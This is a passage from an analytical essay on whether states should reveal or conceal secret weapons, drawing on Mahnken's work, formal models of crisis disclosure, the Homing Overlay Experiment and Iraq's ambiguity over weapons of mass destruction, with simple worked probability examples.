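In a shorter article with the same title as his monograph, Mahnken (2021) says that revealing the two aircraft was part of a long effort to make the Soviet Union spend money and time on defences. The Soviet military already put great emphasis on air defence, so it was likely to spend heavily in response. This is plausible, but the US government also had a practical motive. It said at the time that acknowledging the F-117 would let pilots fly it in daylight and train with other units. It is hard to tell how much the announcement made the Soviet Union spend, because the country collapsed three years later.

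Mahnken describes two kinds of demonstration besides those of new weapons. A *dead end* tempts a rival to spend money on something useless, and a *divestiture* gets some last value from a weapon that is losing its usefulness. He would reveal a weapon if the rival cares about it, the rival's bureaucracy will struggle to respond, a countermeasure would be slow and expensive, and the revealing state can quickly move on to something better. These criteria are broader than Green and Long's because Mahnken sometimes wants the rival to respond.

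Demonstrating a dead-end weapon is a bluff, so it works only if enough demonstrations are of real weapons. Suppose a rival loses 5 by preparing for a weapon and 20 by being unprepared for a real one. The rival should prepare if it thinks the chance that the weapon is real is above one in four. A state can therefore bluff nearly three times for every real weapon it demonstrates, but if it bluffs more often than that, the rival will ignore the real weapons too.

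The United States planned a bluff of this kind in the Homing Overlay Experiment, in which the army fired four missile interceptors at dummy warheads in 1983 and 1984. The first three missed and the fourth hit. In 1993, former officials told *The New York Times* that the programme had rigged the successful test to deceive the Soviet Union. The General Accounting Office, which investigates government programmes for Congress, examined the records the following year. It found a plan to set off explosives in the target if the interceptor came close, so that a near miss would look like a hit. The early interceptors missed by too much for the army to use the trick, and it played no part in the successful test, although the army had heated the target to make it easier to find.

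The case shows how hard it is to deceive only one audience. Members of Congress had approved money for missile defence partly because of such tests, and they wanted to know whether the army had deceived them too.

Governments can also time disclosures to suit their own development. Mahnken writes that China long hid new weapons to avoid provoking other states into a joint response, but later began to display them, as when it paraded an anti-ship ballistic missile in 2015. We would expect this from a rising state that becomes less vulnerable to attack as its weapons become ready for use. He also suggests that a state with a record of hiding weapons and later revealing them may gain a reputation for having more hidden, which would make rivals cautious even about weapons that don't exist.

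### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

Most of these disclosures happened in peacetime. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, December 2024) uses a formal model to examine when a state should reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. In the model, an aggressor and a defender are uncertain about each other's strength. The paper describes the model in words, without equations or estimates, so it offers reasons to reveal a weapon but no evidence that doing so works.

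| Reason to reveal | Circumstances | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| To substitute | the revealing state is much stronger than its rival realises | the rival backs down without a direct show of force |
| To reduce risk | the two sides are about equal, and the rival is gambling | the rival reconsiders the danger |
| To compensate | a war elsewhere has made the revealing state look weak | the rival stops lowering its estimate |

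Mahnken is more sceptical. He thinks revealing a weapon in a crisis is unlikely to overcome the political pressures behind the crisis, and that peacetime disclosure usually works better. Who is right depends partly on how fast the rival can respond. Suppose the chance of war is 40%, and revealing the weapon would cut it to 30%. With the same costs as before, the state expects to lose 24 if it keeps the weapon secret. If it reveals the weapon, it expects to lose 18 if the rival can't counter it before the fighting starts, and 30 if the rival can. So it should reveal the weapon only if the chance of a quick countermeasure is below one half. By this test, it should keep quiet about a software flaw that the rival could fix overnight, but should probably reveal a new aircraft.

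Revealing a weapon to compensate for poor results can also backfire. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons more than the United States does, because Russian forces have performed badly in Ukraine. But if struggling states are three times as likely as successful ones to do this, a display triples the odds that the state is struggling, and the weapon has to be impressive enough to outweigh that evidence of weakness.

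In November 2024, Russia fired a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and President Putin announced it on television the same day. He called the strike a response to Ukraine's use of American and British missiles against targets in Russia. Ukraine fired more American missiles into Russia within days, so the display did not stop those attacks, though it may have made Western governments more cautious in other ways.

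### Iraq and the weapons it did not have

A state may also gain by leaving others unsure whether it has a weapon. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq declared most of its chemical weapons, and UN inspectors supervised their destruction over the next few years. But in 1991 it also secretly destroyed weapons it had not declared, and did not keep adequate records. It denied having made biological weapons until 1995, and stopped cooperating with inspectors in 1998. When the United States and its allies invaded in 2003 to disarm Iraq, they found no stockpiles.

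In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström modeled a small power that can refuse inspections so that a big power doesn't know whether it is armed. They found that this ambiguity can take the place of real weapons, which reduces the small power's incentive to acquire them.

The running example shows how this can happen. Suppose acquiring the capability lowers a state's payoff by 1, and inspectors will show the rival whether the state is armed. An unarmed state gets −1 and an armed one gets 3 − 1 = 2, so every state arms. Without inspections, the rival is willing to hold back if at least a third of states are armed. In equilibrium exactly a third arm, the rival challenges half of all states, and each state gets 1 on average.

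If being openly armed were safe, a state would therefore prefer it to ambiguity about its weapons. Iraq couldn't be openly armed without provoking the United States, but it could prefer ambiguity to being openly unarmed beside a hostile Iran.

To benefit from ambiguity, Iraq needed its two audiences to react differently to the same doubts. Suppose a regional rival holds back if it thinks there is at least a one-third chance that a state is armed. A great power would lose 4 by invading and gain 8 by removing real weapons, so it invades if it thinks the chance is above one half. Any estimate between one third and one half keeps the state safe from both. But if the great power comes to value removing the weapons at 16, it will invade at anything above one quarter, and no estimate keeps the state safe from both. The attacks of 11 September 2001 may have changed American policy in this way, though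 Iraq had nothing to do with them.

### What Iraq's leaders intended

Some of the evidence suggests that Saddam Hussein was deliberately ambiguous about whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Charles Duelfer's 2004 report for the CIA concluded that he wanted Iran to think Iraq might still have them. After his capture, Saddam told an FBI interrogator that he had been more afraid of revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than of how the United States would react when he refused inspections. In *Saddam's Delusions* (2006), Kevin Woods, James Lacey and Williamson Murray report an official's account of a meeting at which Saddam said that Iraq had no such weapons but refused to remove all doubt, because doing so might encourage Israel to attack.

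In *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer disputes that Iraq was deliberately ambiguous about its weapons. She argues that its leaders were unsure how much of their past cheating they could admit without being punished, and that they struggled to make their own officials cooperate with inspectors. Steve Coll adds in *The Achilles Trap* (2024) that Saddam assumed the CIA already knew he had no weapons. If so, he can't have been trying to keep the Americans uncertain, and he would have seen their accusations as a pretext.

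I think a mixture of these explanations is most likely. Saddam could have wanted Iran to be unsure while believing that the United States knew the truth. His statements in captivity are weak evidence on their own, since a prisoner has reasons to present his failures as strategy. Braut-Hegghammer's account of confused officials explains much of Iraq's behaviour without assuming any strategy.

### Why nobody believed Iraq

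In late 2002, Iraq readmitted inspectors and declared that it had no banned weapons. This was true, but Iraq would have said the same if it had been hiding weapons. American intelligence intercepted an order to remove the words "nerve agents" from Iraqi radio instructions, and the US secretary of state played the recording to the United Nations as proof of concealment, but Woods and his co-authors conclude that Iraqi commanders were trying to comply with the inspections.

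It is much harder for a state to prove that it has no weapons than to prove that it does. Suppose a great power is 90% sure that a state has hidden weapons, and inspectors would find them half of the time if they existed. If the inspectors find nothing, the great power is still about 82% sure. To bring that down to 25%, inspectors would need to find hidden weapons more than 96% of the time. A government that thinks its opponent is skilled at hiding things won't believe inspectors are that reliable.

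South Africa had more success than Iraq in showing that it had disarmed. It dismantled its six nuclear weapons before revealing in 1993 that they had existed, and then gave international inspectors access to its sites and records. The inspectors could compare the nuclear material it declared with what its plants could have made, whereas Iraq had destroyed much of the evidence that could have cleared it. It also helped that South Africa was trying to rejoin the international community and no longer had a reason to frighten its neighbours.

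### The cases historians can't see

The historical record is a biased guide to how well secrecy works, because governments don't release their best secrets. Suppose that half of all secret weapons work as planned, but only 10% of the successes become public, compared with 60% of the failures. Out of 100 secret weapons, historians would learn of 5 successes and 30 failures, and might conclude that secrecy works one time in seven. The bias could also go the other way if governments publicize their successes and hide their failures. Jensen and colleagues cite this uneven record as a reason to rely on models, though we can't learn from a model how often its assumptions hold.

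It is equally hard to tell whether disclosure works, because a deterred war never happens. In the calculation at the start of this section, revealing a weapon cut the annual chance of war from 2% to 1%. Over ten years, this raises the chance of peace from about 82% to about 90%, so a peaceful decade after a disclosure is almost no evidence that it helped. A historian would need roughly 250 such decades with disclosure and 250 without to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

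Comparing the known cases doesn't solve the problem, because states choose when to reveal their weapons. If Green and Long are right, states reveal them mainly when countermeasures are unlikely. Disclosure will then look safer than it would be for the weapons states hide.

The other side's records would be the best evidence of whether revealing or hiding a weapon worked, because they could show what that side's leaders noticed and whether it changed their minds. Historians have unusually good records of this kind for Iraq because the invading armies captured the government's files and interrogated its leaders. States that avoided a war by hiding or revealing a weapon still control their own archives and can keep them closed.
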